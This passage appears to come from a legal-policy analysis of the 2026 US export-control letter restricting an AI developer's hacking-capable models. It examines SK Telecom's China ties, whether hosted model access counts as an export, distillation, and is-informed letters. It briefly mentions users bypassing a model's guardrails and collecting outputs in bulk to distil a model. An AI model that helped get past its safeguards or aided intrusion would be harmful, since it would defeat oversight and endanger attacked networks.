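SK Telecom is a South Korean company with its head office in Seoul and shares listed in Seoul and New York. Like every other Korean company, it is a foreign person under the EAR. Its parent is SK Group, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *SK Telecom*, a profile with figures from 2019, describes the group's interest as controlling. It lists SK Holdings' share as 26.8 per cent and that of the National Pension Service, South Korea's public pension fund, as 11.1 per cent. These figures are old and leave about 62 per cent with other shareholders, but the press accounts of the affair point to SK Group's investments in China, not to Chinese investors in SK Telecom. On the available evidence, SK Telecom is not linked to China by incorporation, headquarters or majority ownership, and nothing suggests a Chinese minority stake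 large enough to be a red flag.

SK Telecom does very little business in China. Its Chinese subsidiary, an investment company in Beijing, had 2024 revenue of 2.88 billion won, or about $1.9 million (SK Telecom, 2025). That was 0.016 per cent of the company's total revenue of 17.9 trillion won, and the American subsidiary brought in nearly five times as much as the Chinese one. The company reported seven staff in China, which seems to count only local hires, because the figures for each country add up to the total for local hires. It also reported 15 expatriate staff worldwide but did not break that number down by country. Even if all of them worked in China, the total there would be 22, out of about 5,500 employees.

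SK Telecom's more substantial tie to China is in the past. In 2004, it formed a wireless joint venture called UNISK with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. Two years later, it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. By the summer of 2007 it had converted all of them, which gave it 6.6 per cent of China Unicom and made it the second-largest shareholder, according to FinanceAsia. China Unicom's merger with another carrier, China Netcom, diluted the stake to 3.8 per cent, and in September 2009 SK Telecom agreed to sell it for $1.3 billion. *SK Telecom to Sell 3.8% Stake in China Unicom* (Kim, 2009) described the sale as a complete withdrawal from the Chinese telecoms market. SK Telecom's chief executive was to resign from China Unicom's board once the sale went through.

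The withdrawal was not quite complete. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Telecom listed an investment in UNISK worth roughly $17 million in its 2025 filing with the US securities regulator. That is less than 0.1% of SK Telecom's total assets.

These investments gave a Korean company a share in Chinese businesses, whereas ownership tests are meant to detect Chinese stakes in foreign companies. SK Telecom's former seat on China Unicom's board gave it some influence over China Unicom, but gave China Unicom no say in how SK Telecom was run. If China Unicom were on the Entity List and the affiliates rule were in force, the rule might cover UNISK, depending on China Unicom's share of it, but would not extend from UNISK to SK Telecom. A joint venture can also matter because engineers from both partners may work together and share systems, and because a partner with money invested in China has something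 to lose there. It is unclear how much of this applies to UNISK today, though the size of the investment suggests not much.

A wider definition of a link to China includes the business interests of sister companies. SK Group's affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors, energy and other industries, according to Tom's Hardware, and The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* also mentions the group's major business interests in China. The worry is presumably that Beijing could use those interests to pressure the group into securing a favour from SK Telecom. That is possible, but neither article reports that it has happened. The same reasoning would also apply to many multinational companies, including American ones with factories in China.

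SK Telecom has also had a serious security failure. On a call about its 2025 results, published in AllMind's *SKM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, executives said that net income had fallen 73 per cent, mainly because of penalties after a "cybersecurity incident". They said the incident's financial impact was also one reason for paying no fourth-quarter dividend. This does not show that the attackers were Chinese, but an official might reasonably worry about giving a powerful hacking tool to a recently breached company, since anyone who took over the right accounts could use the tool too.

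Exposure to hacking is an odd test of links to China, though, because it would exclude the victims of Chinese espionage along with those who collaborate in it. The companies with the most to gain from Project Glasswing would also be among the most likely to fail the test.

Another possible test is whether a carrier uses Chinese equipment. By that test, LG Uplus would have a more obvious link to China than its domestic rival SK Telecom. LG Uplus uses equipment from Huawei, which is on the Entity List, in both its fixed and mobile networks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. LG Uplus said it had never applied for access to Mythos.

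SK Telecom has some connection to China through a joint venture and its sister companies, but no published rule disqualifies it for either. To exclude it, someone had to judge that these connections, or something officials have not disclosed, made the risk too high. That judgement may have been right, perhaps because of intelligence that officials could not publish, but outsiders cannot check.

### Why SK Telecom and not SK hynix?

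강 (2026), in *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류···'삼전·하이닉스'와 동승*, lists SK Group's chipmaker, SK hynix, among the Korean participants in Glasswing, along with SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a government body. No US objection to SK hynix has been reported. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SK Group's Chinese business was the problem, because the group's interests in Chinese semiconductors are surely closer to SK hynix's business than to SK Telecom's.

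One possible explanation is that American officials may hesitate to offend companies that the US AI industry depends on. SK hynix and Samsung are among the largest suppliers of chips for AI hardware, and both have invested in Anthropic. Those investments give Anthropic a reason to want SK hynix in the programme, but they don't explain why the White House would tolerate a company it considered dangerous.

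The difference between the two businesses seems a better explanation. A mobile carrier handles the calls, messages and location data of millions of people, which makes it a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. SK Telecom also had the recent breach and a direct connection to a Chinese state carrier through UNISK. If these were the reasons, the concern was largely about what an intruder or a partner could do inside a telecoms network, and "ties to China" described it poorly. This is only an inference from public facts, and officials may also have raised SK hynix without anyone reporting it.

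The end of the export controls removed the licence requirement for every Korean company, but it did not resolve the particular objection to SK Telecom, which had lost access at the White House's request before that requirement existed. In *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*, 김 (2026) nevertheless expected on July 1 that major Korean companies would regain access, and the headline described SK Telecom as relieved, along with Samsung and SK hynix.

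### Should officials have to publish the test?

The first argument for discretion is that ownership is a poor measure of whether a model, or what someone learns from it, could reach the Chinese state. That could happen through a minority shareholder with unusual powers, a manager under pressure, a joint venture's shared computers or a hacked account, and a company can have any of these problems even if it has no Chinese shareholders. Owners can also evade a fixed threshold, for example by selling shares until they hold 49 per cent. Anthropic changed its own policy because companies had found a way around a rule based on location. Individual judgement is also practical here, because Glasswing had few enough members for officials to examine each one, and a mistake with a model like Mythos could be serious.

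However, a company cannot screen its partners against an unpublished standard. Anthropic had an ownership policy and required Glasswing members to meet security conditions. If SK Telecom satisfied both, it is hard to say what further check would have revealed that the White House would object. SK Telecom could sell its $17 million stake in UNISK, but it cannot know whether that would help, and it can do nothing about its sister companies' factories. A cautious American developer might respond by refusing every foreign partner with significant business in China, which would exclude far more companies than officials want. Without a published standard, it is also impossible to tell whether officials had a good reason to treat SK Telecom and SK hynix differently.

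I think the argument for discretion is strong, but it supports case-by-case decisions, not secret criteria. BIS's affiliates rule already combines a fixed threshold with published warning signs that require a closer look. Officials could add joint ventures with Chinese state companies, or a recent unexplained breach, to such a list without revealing any intelligence. They would sometimes still need to refuse a company for reasons they couldn't disclose, but this does much less damage before the company gets access than after. SK Telecom was apparently not on the administration's list of approved Mythos users, so requiring approval for every new partner might have prevented the dispute even if the test for links to China had stayed vague.

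## Does letting a foreign firm use a hosted AI model count as an export?

Most of BIS's licence requirements apply to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. If a customer can use a model without any of these occurring, those requirements do not apply, whatever ties the customer has to China. BIS can also restrict certain support that Americans give to weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence services, even when no item is transferred, but the June 2026 letter did not rely on that power.

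Suppose an American developer sends a South Korean company a copy of a model's weights, has its engineers explain on a video call how they trained the model, and gives the company's staff in Seoul accounts to use the model on servers in Virginia. Sending the weights and explaining the training are exports, although the developer would usually need no licence for either under current rules. Providing the accounts is probably not an export, at least on the reading of the EAR that BIS has published since 2009. Yet Commerce restricted this kind of access in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about transfers of technology to cover "mere usage".

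### A copy of the weights

The developer exports the weights when it emails them to Seoul or lets the company download them there, because a file has left the United States. The EAR cover both software and technology when they cross the border, so it does not matter which of the two the weights are.

The distinction matters if the Korean company's engineers visit California and examine the weights there. A release inside the United States is a deemed export only if it involves technology or source code. ECRA defines technology as information, "in tangible or intangible form", that is necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. Weights fit this definition reasonably well, because nobody can run a model without them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, concludes that access to weights is probably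 a release of technology. It cites law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself". The EAR's definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to 1996 or earlier, so the drafters did not have AI in mind.

The EAR exclude published technology and software, meaning unclassified material that anyone may obtain and pass on. If a developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, a Korean or Chinese company can take a copy without involving BIS.

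Harvard Law Review suggests that this exclusion, which covers widely disseminated software, might also have given Anthropic a "plausible out" in June. That seems doubtful, because the public could buy access to Fable 5 as a service but could not obtain the model itself or pass it on, and Mythos 5 went only to selected partners.

### How BIS controlled weights and then stopped

BIS has published only one licence requirement aimed at model weights, the entry for closed models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The entry set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The number of operations was only a rough guide to what a model could do, but a developer could calculate it before anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities. BIS left out open-weight models, which was consistent with the exclusion for published material.

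Under the rule, the strictest control on weights that the United States has published, a company like SK Telecom could probably have received a frontier model's weights without an individual licence. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes a licence exception that let developers send controlled weights to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in certain allied countries. The recipient could not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, and other conditions applied. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists South Korea among the eligible countries, along with Japan, Taiwan and much of western Europe.

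BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". In guidance a year later, BIS (2026) repeated that it was not enforcing the rule, so the entry for weights had no effect in the months before BIS deleted it.

The Commerce Control List currently has no entry for model weights. A closed American model's weights are still subject to the EAR, but they normally fall into EAR99, the catch-all category for items not on the list. A model built specifically to write attack software might fall under an older entry, but a general-purpose model presumably does not. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, unless controls on destinations, listed parties or end uses apply or BIS requires one by letter.

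An American developer could therefore probably send its best model's weights to a customer in Seoul without asking BIS, if it had no reason to suspect a forbidden use or user. Commercial and security concerns keep developers from doing this. The published law is much more permissive about sending weights than the June order was about hosted access, although only the weights would give the customer a copy to keep.

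### The engineers' call

The video call is an export even though nobody sends a file, because speech can release technology and the engineers' words go from California to Seoul. The same conversation in a California meeting room would be a deemed export.

It is harder to determine how much of the conversation is technology. If the engineers explain a method they have already described in a public paper, that part is outside the EAR. If they describe an unpublished mixture of training data, or explain why a large training run kept failing and how they fixed it, they are giving the company information about how to develop software.

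Whether the engineers need a licence depends on a narrower test. Mayer Brown points out that the statute refers to information "necessary" for an item, whereas the EAR use the word "required". The EAR define required technology as only the portion peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled level of performance. For a chip that BIS controls above a certain speed, this would include the design technique that gets it past that speed, but not the ordinary engineering it shares with slower chips. The Commerce Control List sets no performance level for AI models, so the engineers' training advice cannot help the company reach a controlled level. They would need a licence to explain how to design a listed chip.

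Know-how can also reach a customer that only has hosted access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) and the National Law Review warn that a cloud provider can export technology through manuals, instructions or technical assistance, even if the cloud service itself is not an export. A Glasswing partner whose staff regularly talked to Anthropic's engineers might have received technology this way. But the export would have been the advice, which Anthropic could have stopped giving without cutting off access to the model.

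### Hosted access

When someone at the Korean company asks the model a question, the text goes to Virginia and an answer comes back, but the company never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Apart from their limits on support by Americans, the EAR regulate transfers of items, not services as such. To treat this exchange as an export, BIS has to identify the item the Korean company received.

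It is hard to argue that the company received the model. For users in the United States, the theory would be that the developer had released the model's technology to them, which Harvard Law Review calls "a considerable stretch". In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a person who briefly sees an item has not necessarily received the technology in it, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The technology must actually be revealed. If using a model does not reveal its technology, Commerce had no authority under the deemed-export rule to bar foreign users in the United States from using it. For users in Seoul, BIS could rely on the broader definition of an export, which covers shipment or transmission abroad, but the model has not been transmitted to them either.

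Hosting a model on servers abroad can involve an export. If the developer serves Korean customers from a data centre near Seoul, it has to place usable weights there, and that is an export to South Korea whoever owns the data centre. Its customers still do not receive the weights when they use the model.

BIS considered similar questions in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the EAR apply to their situation. BIS (2009) decided that renting out computing capacity for customers to store data or run programs was not subject to the EAR. If a customer used the service to send controlled data abroad, the customer was the exporter. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) observes that this put the burden of compliance on users, and that the opinions addressed only a limited range of situations.

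The second opinion, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (January 2011, in BIS's *Advisory Opinions*), concerned a provider whose foreign employees might see controlled data that customers had stored. BIS decided that the provider was not making a deemed export to its employees because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) criticized the opinion and described the reasoning of the 2009 opinion as somewhat at odds with normal export concepts.

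The opinion of November 2014 is the closest to the Korean company's situation, because it concerned software that the provider supplied. BIS (2014) answered a question about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all the features of an application without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user who edits pictures with Adobe Photoshop on an American server and can do everything that a person with an installed copy can do. According to a summary by the lawyer Thomas DeButts (2014), BIS nevertheless concluded that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export it to them.

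Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states this position only for foreign users who cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Some cloud services load part of their software onto the user's computer to make it run faster, and the National Law Review warns that this part is an export. An AI developer's phone app is an export for the same reason, but a chat window does not contain the model. The key that a customer uses to connect to the developer's programming interface does not seem to be a problem either, since it gives access to a service and not a copy of the software.

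An advisory opinion is not a regulation, and BIS can reverse it. But all three opinions were still on its website on June 30, 2026, according to Mayer Brown, more than two weeks after Commerce took the opposite position with Anthropic. Companies had relied on them for years when deciding whether they could sell online software to foreigners. If BIS now thinks the opinions are wrong, that affects the whole cloud industry, and the agency would need a way to distinguish hosted AI models like Claude from other online software like Photoshop.

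### Two ways to distinguish an AI model from other cloud software

One possible distinction is distillation, since hosted access arguably gradually releases the technology inside the model to a user who collects enough answers. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to make this argument and compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can work backwards from object code towards the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Access is therefore not a release just because a user could laboriously extract the technology.

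The comparison works for foreign users in the United States but less well for those in Seoul, because object code that leaves the country is an export like any other software. The 2014 opinion is the better answer for users abroad. The distillation argument is also too broad. Under it, the Korean company's first question would count as an export of the model because somebody else might send millions of questions for another purpose. The argument would be more convincing against a customer whom the developer had caught collecting outputs in bulk.

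The other distinction is that an AI model can give its user information that the user did not have, and that information does cross the border. When a foreign user edits a picture in Photoshop, the result is mostly the user's own material. Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual output might be "technology" in its own right if it contains information necessary to develop an EAR-controlled item. This avoids having to show that the user received the model, because the user certainly received the output. It also weakens the comparison with the 2009 opinion, in which the customer supplied the data and so was the exporter.

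A model's answers can arguably be exports even if its weights stay in the country, for example if it tells a foreign user how to make a nerve agent. For Mythos, the most relevant controlled category is technology for developing "intrusion software", which is already on the Commerce Control List. That entry has an exception for information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The exception would probably cover much of a Glasswing partner's intended use of the model, but not a Korean employee's request for help breaking into a competitor's network.

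This theory seems sound for some outputs, but it does not support a licence requirement for a whole model. Most answers are unrelated to any controlled item, and many repeat published information. The June letter restricted the two models themselves, but Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review note that it did not identify the controlled items that the models' technology was supposed to relate to. Harvard Law Review adds that answers that do not exist yet are only "potential access". That objection is weaker, because a licence requirement always applies to transfers that have not happened yet.

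The government might reply that nobody can classify millions of answers one by one, so it has to control access to the model that produces them. This is a serious practical point, especially if users can get around the model's safeguards. But the EAR do not generally let BIS require a licence for everything a company sends abroad just because some of it might need one. An engineering firm that employs a weapons expert does not need a licence for every phone call it makes abroad. A rule based on this theory would more naturally require developers to block particular kinds of answers to particular users, which they already try to do.

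### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would settle most of this by letting Commerce control remote access as a separate category, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House-passed version defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection" from a different location. Commerce could control that access if the Secretary determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would also extend ECRA's penalties to unauthorised remote access and to providing it.

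The bill's supporters mostly talk about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips, but the definition is not limited to chips. Weights on a server in Virginia are an item under US jurisdiction, and the Korean company uses them over the internet. The bill would also reach a Korean citizen who connected from New York, since it requires the user to be a foreign person in a different place from the item, not necessarily in a different country. Commerce would not have to show that the user had received any technology. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they addressed and their likely effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

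The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It went to the Senate's banking committee, which already had a Senate version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from two Republicans and two Democrats. In June 2026, Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed the House bill's last action as January 13. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

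Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence against the June order, because Congress would not need to give BIS the power to regulate remote access if BIS already had it. The sponsors' statements support this. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's announcement of the Senate version, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), said that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". Two weeks after the June order, two members of the House introduced another bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce. They argued that existing controls restricted sales of advanced chips but still did not adequately deal with remote use, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* by the news agency IANS (2026).

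This argument is suggestive but not decisive. Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has, or to end a dispute about it, and "not explicitly" leaves room for an implicit power. The views of members of Congress in 2025 are also weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. A better argument is that Congress did not add remote access to ECRA, though it could easily have done so if it had wanted to change BIS's position. BIS had published all three cloud opinions by the end of 2014, and cloud computing was a huge industry by 2018.

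### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on "Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology". Despite its title, the rule controls chips and the equipment that contains them, not the use of AI models. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19 without waiting for public comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027.

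The rule addresses a way around the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in which a Chinese company rents time on the chips in another country. Wiley explains that, because of the cloud opinions, US export controls had not prevented data centres from selling such access. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already limited remote access through conditions on chip licences, but the new rule applies much more widely.

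The main provision is an end-use control. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies covered by the rule's headquarters test, such as Chinese ones. Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many operations a chip can perform each second with the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked data centres that function as one, because the rule counts their computing power together.

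The Korean company could easily come under this rule by renting chips to a Chinese customer, but not by using an American AI model. Suppose it buys several thousand advanced chips for a data centre in Seoul and plans to rent 1,000 H100s, or their equivalent, to a company from Beijing. An American supplier that knows of the plan needs a licence to deliver the chips. The change of use can also trigger the requirement if the Korean company buys the chips for its own customers and finds the Chinese tenant a year later. The rule does not restrict what the company's staff may ask a hosted model or what the model may answer, because their questions do not involve supplying chips for a Chinese customer.

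For data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale, the rule comes closer to regulating a service. They must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to continue those services or "face future export restrictions". Even here, BIS is threatening the operator's future hardware supply. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable, so BIS may be claiming more than the text of the control requires. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

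BIS may have chosen to control the chips partly because it doubted that it could control their use, but the chips are also easier to control. They remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States, whereas the company renting them out is often a foreign business with no other connection to the country. The rule is also weaker evidence than usual of what BIS's specialists believe, because BIS says it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

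A large Chinese customer of a hosted AI model could still be a difficult case, because answering its requests might take more than 750 H100s' worth of computing power, and someone could argue that the data centre was providing that power "for" the customer. If BIS accepted this argument, the licence would be for delivering chips to the data centre, and whether it was needed would depend on the number of chips. A small customer could therefore use even the most dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

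## Can the government put one company under a licence requirement by letter?

BIS has imposed licence requirements by letter for years. The regulations let it tell a single company that certain transfers now need a licence, and the company must comply as soon as it is notified. Most known letters concerned one suspicious customer or a few products bound for China, but the letter Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 covered every foreign person. Neither of the two provisions it cited clearly allows such a broad requirement, even if hosted access counts as an export.

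### How an is-informed letter works

These are called "is informed" letters because the regulations allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to "inform" a company that it needs a licence. According to the bureau's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024), each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence, and the policy BIS will follow in reviewing applications. The guidance does not mention evidence, so a company may have to stop a sale without learning what its customer is supposed to have done. BIS penalises a breach of the letter as it would a breach of any other licence requirement.

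BIS also has milder ways to warn a company. In a Project Guardian request, it asks the company to watch for a particular buyer or product inquiry, refuse or suspend any such order, and call the local enforcement office. In a "red flag" letter, it warns that a customer may have illegally passed on earlier purchases, and the company must resolve the concern before selling to that customer again. The request to drop SK Telecom resembled a Project Guardian request, though it reportedly came from the White House rather than BIS.

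An is-informed letter takes effect at once because BIS does not have to propose a rule, collect comments or publish the result. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the purpose of the tool is to avoid that delay. The speed is useful when a suspicious shipment is about to leave.

The letters bind only the companies that receive them, so a competitor that has not received one can lawfully make the same sale. The letters are not published, which presumably keeps a suspect customer from learning what the government knows. Outsiders usually learn of a letter when a listed company has to disclose it to investors. Anthropic was not yet listed in June 2026, and the text of its letter became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

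A letter does not need an expiry date. It can end when BIS withdraws it in a second letter or when a public restriction replaces it. Just Security notes that these letters often precede broader public restrictions.

### From one customer to a whole country

An early letter to Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, shows how these letters were traditionally used. On November 2, 2021, BIS told Cadence that a Chinese customer called CSCC posed an unacceptable risk of acting as a front for NUDT, a Chinese military university that already faced licence requirements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, BIS added CSCC to the Entity List in June 2022, which extended the restriction to every supplier. If officials had evidence that SK Telecom was a channel to a Chinese military user, a letter to Anthropic about that one company would have followed this pattern.

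The 2022 letters restricted products rather than a customer. On August 26, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 AI chips to China or Russia, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100's performance. The stated reason was the risk of a military end use or end user in China, as quoted in ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*. Nvidia's competitor AMD had to stop sending its MI250 chip to China but could still sell its MI100 there. McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022) reported that the government made no formal announcement. The public learned of the restrictions from the companies. BIS rarely used such letters at the time, according to Lowenstein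 Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022).

BIS used these letters more often in 2025. On April 9, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its H20 chip to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products*, the reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, the government said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

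On May 23, 2025, Cadence received another letter, which required a licence for chip-design software and technology in two existing entries of the Commerce Control List whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user elsewhere. TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license* reports that BIS again cited an unacceptable risk of military use. Synopsys and Siemens, which also make chip-design software, received similar instructions. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called it novel to treat China itself, rather than particular companies there, as the risk, though BIS had already done much the same for chips in its 2022 letter to Nvidia. Chinese customers could keep using software they had installed, but the suppliers could not send them updates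 or patches.

BIS withdrew the chip-design letters on July 2, and Synopsys (2025) announced the same day that it was restoring access for its Chinese customers. Less than a month earlier, Washington and Beijing had agreed to relax some of their export restrictions on each other, including China's on critical minerals. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) describes a withdrawal letter to Enterprise Products, a pipeline company that BIS had restricted in the same way. In the letter, BIS reminded the company that all other export rules still applied and that it had to keep its shipping records from the restriction period. The timing suggests that BIS lifted these requirements because of the trade deal, not because the military risk had gone away. In Anthropic's case, the company, not a foreign government, made commitments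 before the restrictions ended.

The earlier letters all covered products that the recipient delivered to its customers, and they applied to particular countries or a particular customer. Nvidia could still sell A100s in Japan without asking BIS. The letters also defined their scope in technical terms that engineers could apply, such as a chip's bandwidth or an entry on the control list. Direct competitors received similar letters in 2022 and in May 2025. In June 2026, Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models by name, for allies and adversaries alike, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities.

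### The wording of the June 12 letter

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter himself, although the regulation it cited gives the power to BIS. This probably makes no legal difference, because BIS is part of his department. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story republished by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, under which Anthropic had to apply "until further notice" for an "individually-validated license" before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also included instructions for applying.

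The letter's stated concern was military intelligence. It did not mention the guardrail bypass or any other cybersecurity concern, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser whom Gizmodo quotes, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because it restricted exports and he does not regard use through an interface as an export. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept both services running and complied by keeping the models' weights away from foreign persons, but few companies would risk criminal penalties by relying on that reading.

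Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the letter, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Both are more specific than ECRA's general provision for notifying individual companies, which the letter did not use.

### Does an emerging technology have to be identified first?

Section 4817 concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Subsection (b)(1), reproduced on FindLaw, requires the Secretary of Commerce to control these technologies by publishing regulations or by interim measures, which can include "informing a person that a license is required". Congress therefore expressly allowed Commerce to use letters here, but only for "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)".

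Subsection (a) requires the President to establish a regular process for identifying such technology, involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies. The process must draw on public and classified information and consider what other countries are developing, how controls would affect research in the United States, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. It must also include "a notice and comment period". Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after ECRA became law, likewise read the section as requiring an interagency process.

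On the most natural reading, the government must identify a technology before it can use a letter to control it. The government could object that this makes interim controls nearly useless, since an emergency would be over before the comment period closed. But the word "interim" still has a purpose, because the agencies may need months after identifying a technology to agree on the details of a permanent rule, and Commerce can use letters in the meantime.

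A better argument for the government is that the agencies need only identify a type of technology, not each new product. If they had already identified frontier AI models as a category, a new version of Claude would not need its own comment period. The government would then have to point to that earlier decision. One candidate is the AI Diffusion Rule, but it controlled model weights, not access, and the administration had disowned it a year before. The government also has no settled practice to cite, since Commerce had never used this power before, according to an export control expert who spoke to Reuters.

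Four House members raised this point in their June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it. That is the right question, although the letter cites the wrong subsection for the process.

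The statute also requires the Secretary, in setting the level of control, to take into account the countries to which the United States restricts exports and the potential end uses and end users. This allows a worldwide requirement but makes one hard to justify without explaining why France needs the same treatment as Russia. Under section 4817, Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished item that it generally offers to its customers. Commerce may still require one, but Congress evidently considered ordinary sales less worrying.

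Commerce also may not use section 4817 to control anything described in section 1702(b) of the same title, a provision that protects "informational materials" from the President's emergency economic powers. Harvard Law Review says the EAR lack this limit. That is true of most export controls, but section 4817 incorporates the limit for controls on emerging technology. Whether a model or its answers are informational materials is an open question. By relying on section 4817, Commerce gave its opponents an argument they would not have had against most other export controls.

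### Can a rule about military intelligence cover everyone?

Section 4817 has no list of countries, so it would have been the better basis for a worldwide requirement if Commerce had followed the procedure it requires. Section 744.22 requires no comparable procedure, but it covers a much narrower subject.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* in 2021 to carry out an instruction in ECRA to control support for foreign military intelligence services. The rule begins with a general ban on unlicensed exports that the exporter knows are for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. Under paragraph (b), whether or not the exporter knows of such a use, BIS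 can inform the company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a use or user.

The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. China's civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, does not fit this definition; the rule points to section 744.21 for other government intelligence organisations. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items to support one of these organisations. Searching a foreign company's software for flaws would not obviously qualify, so the government has a better argument if it focuses on who might use the models.

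Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk. Paragraph (b) also gives the government some discretion, because it covers "any item subject to the EAR" and extends to the listed countries' military intelligence "wherever located". BIS could therefore restrict sales to a trader in Dubai if it feared he would pass the goods to the GRU.

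The government can extend this reasoning a long way for Fable 5, which was on general sale. A GRU officer could open an account under a false name and pretend to be Canadian. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, and it already prohibited use from within China, so a letter limited to users in the listed countries might have changed little. But the officer could just as easily pretend to be American, and the letter let Americans keep using the model. Anthropic closed this route by shutting the service down for everyone, which the letter did not require.

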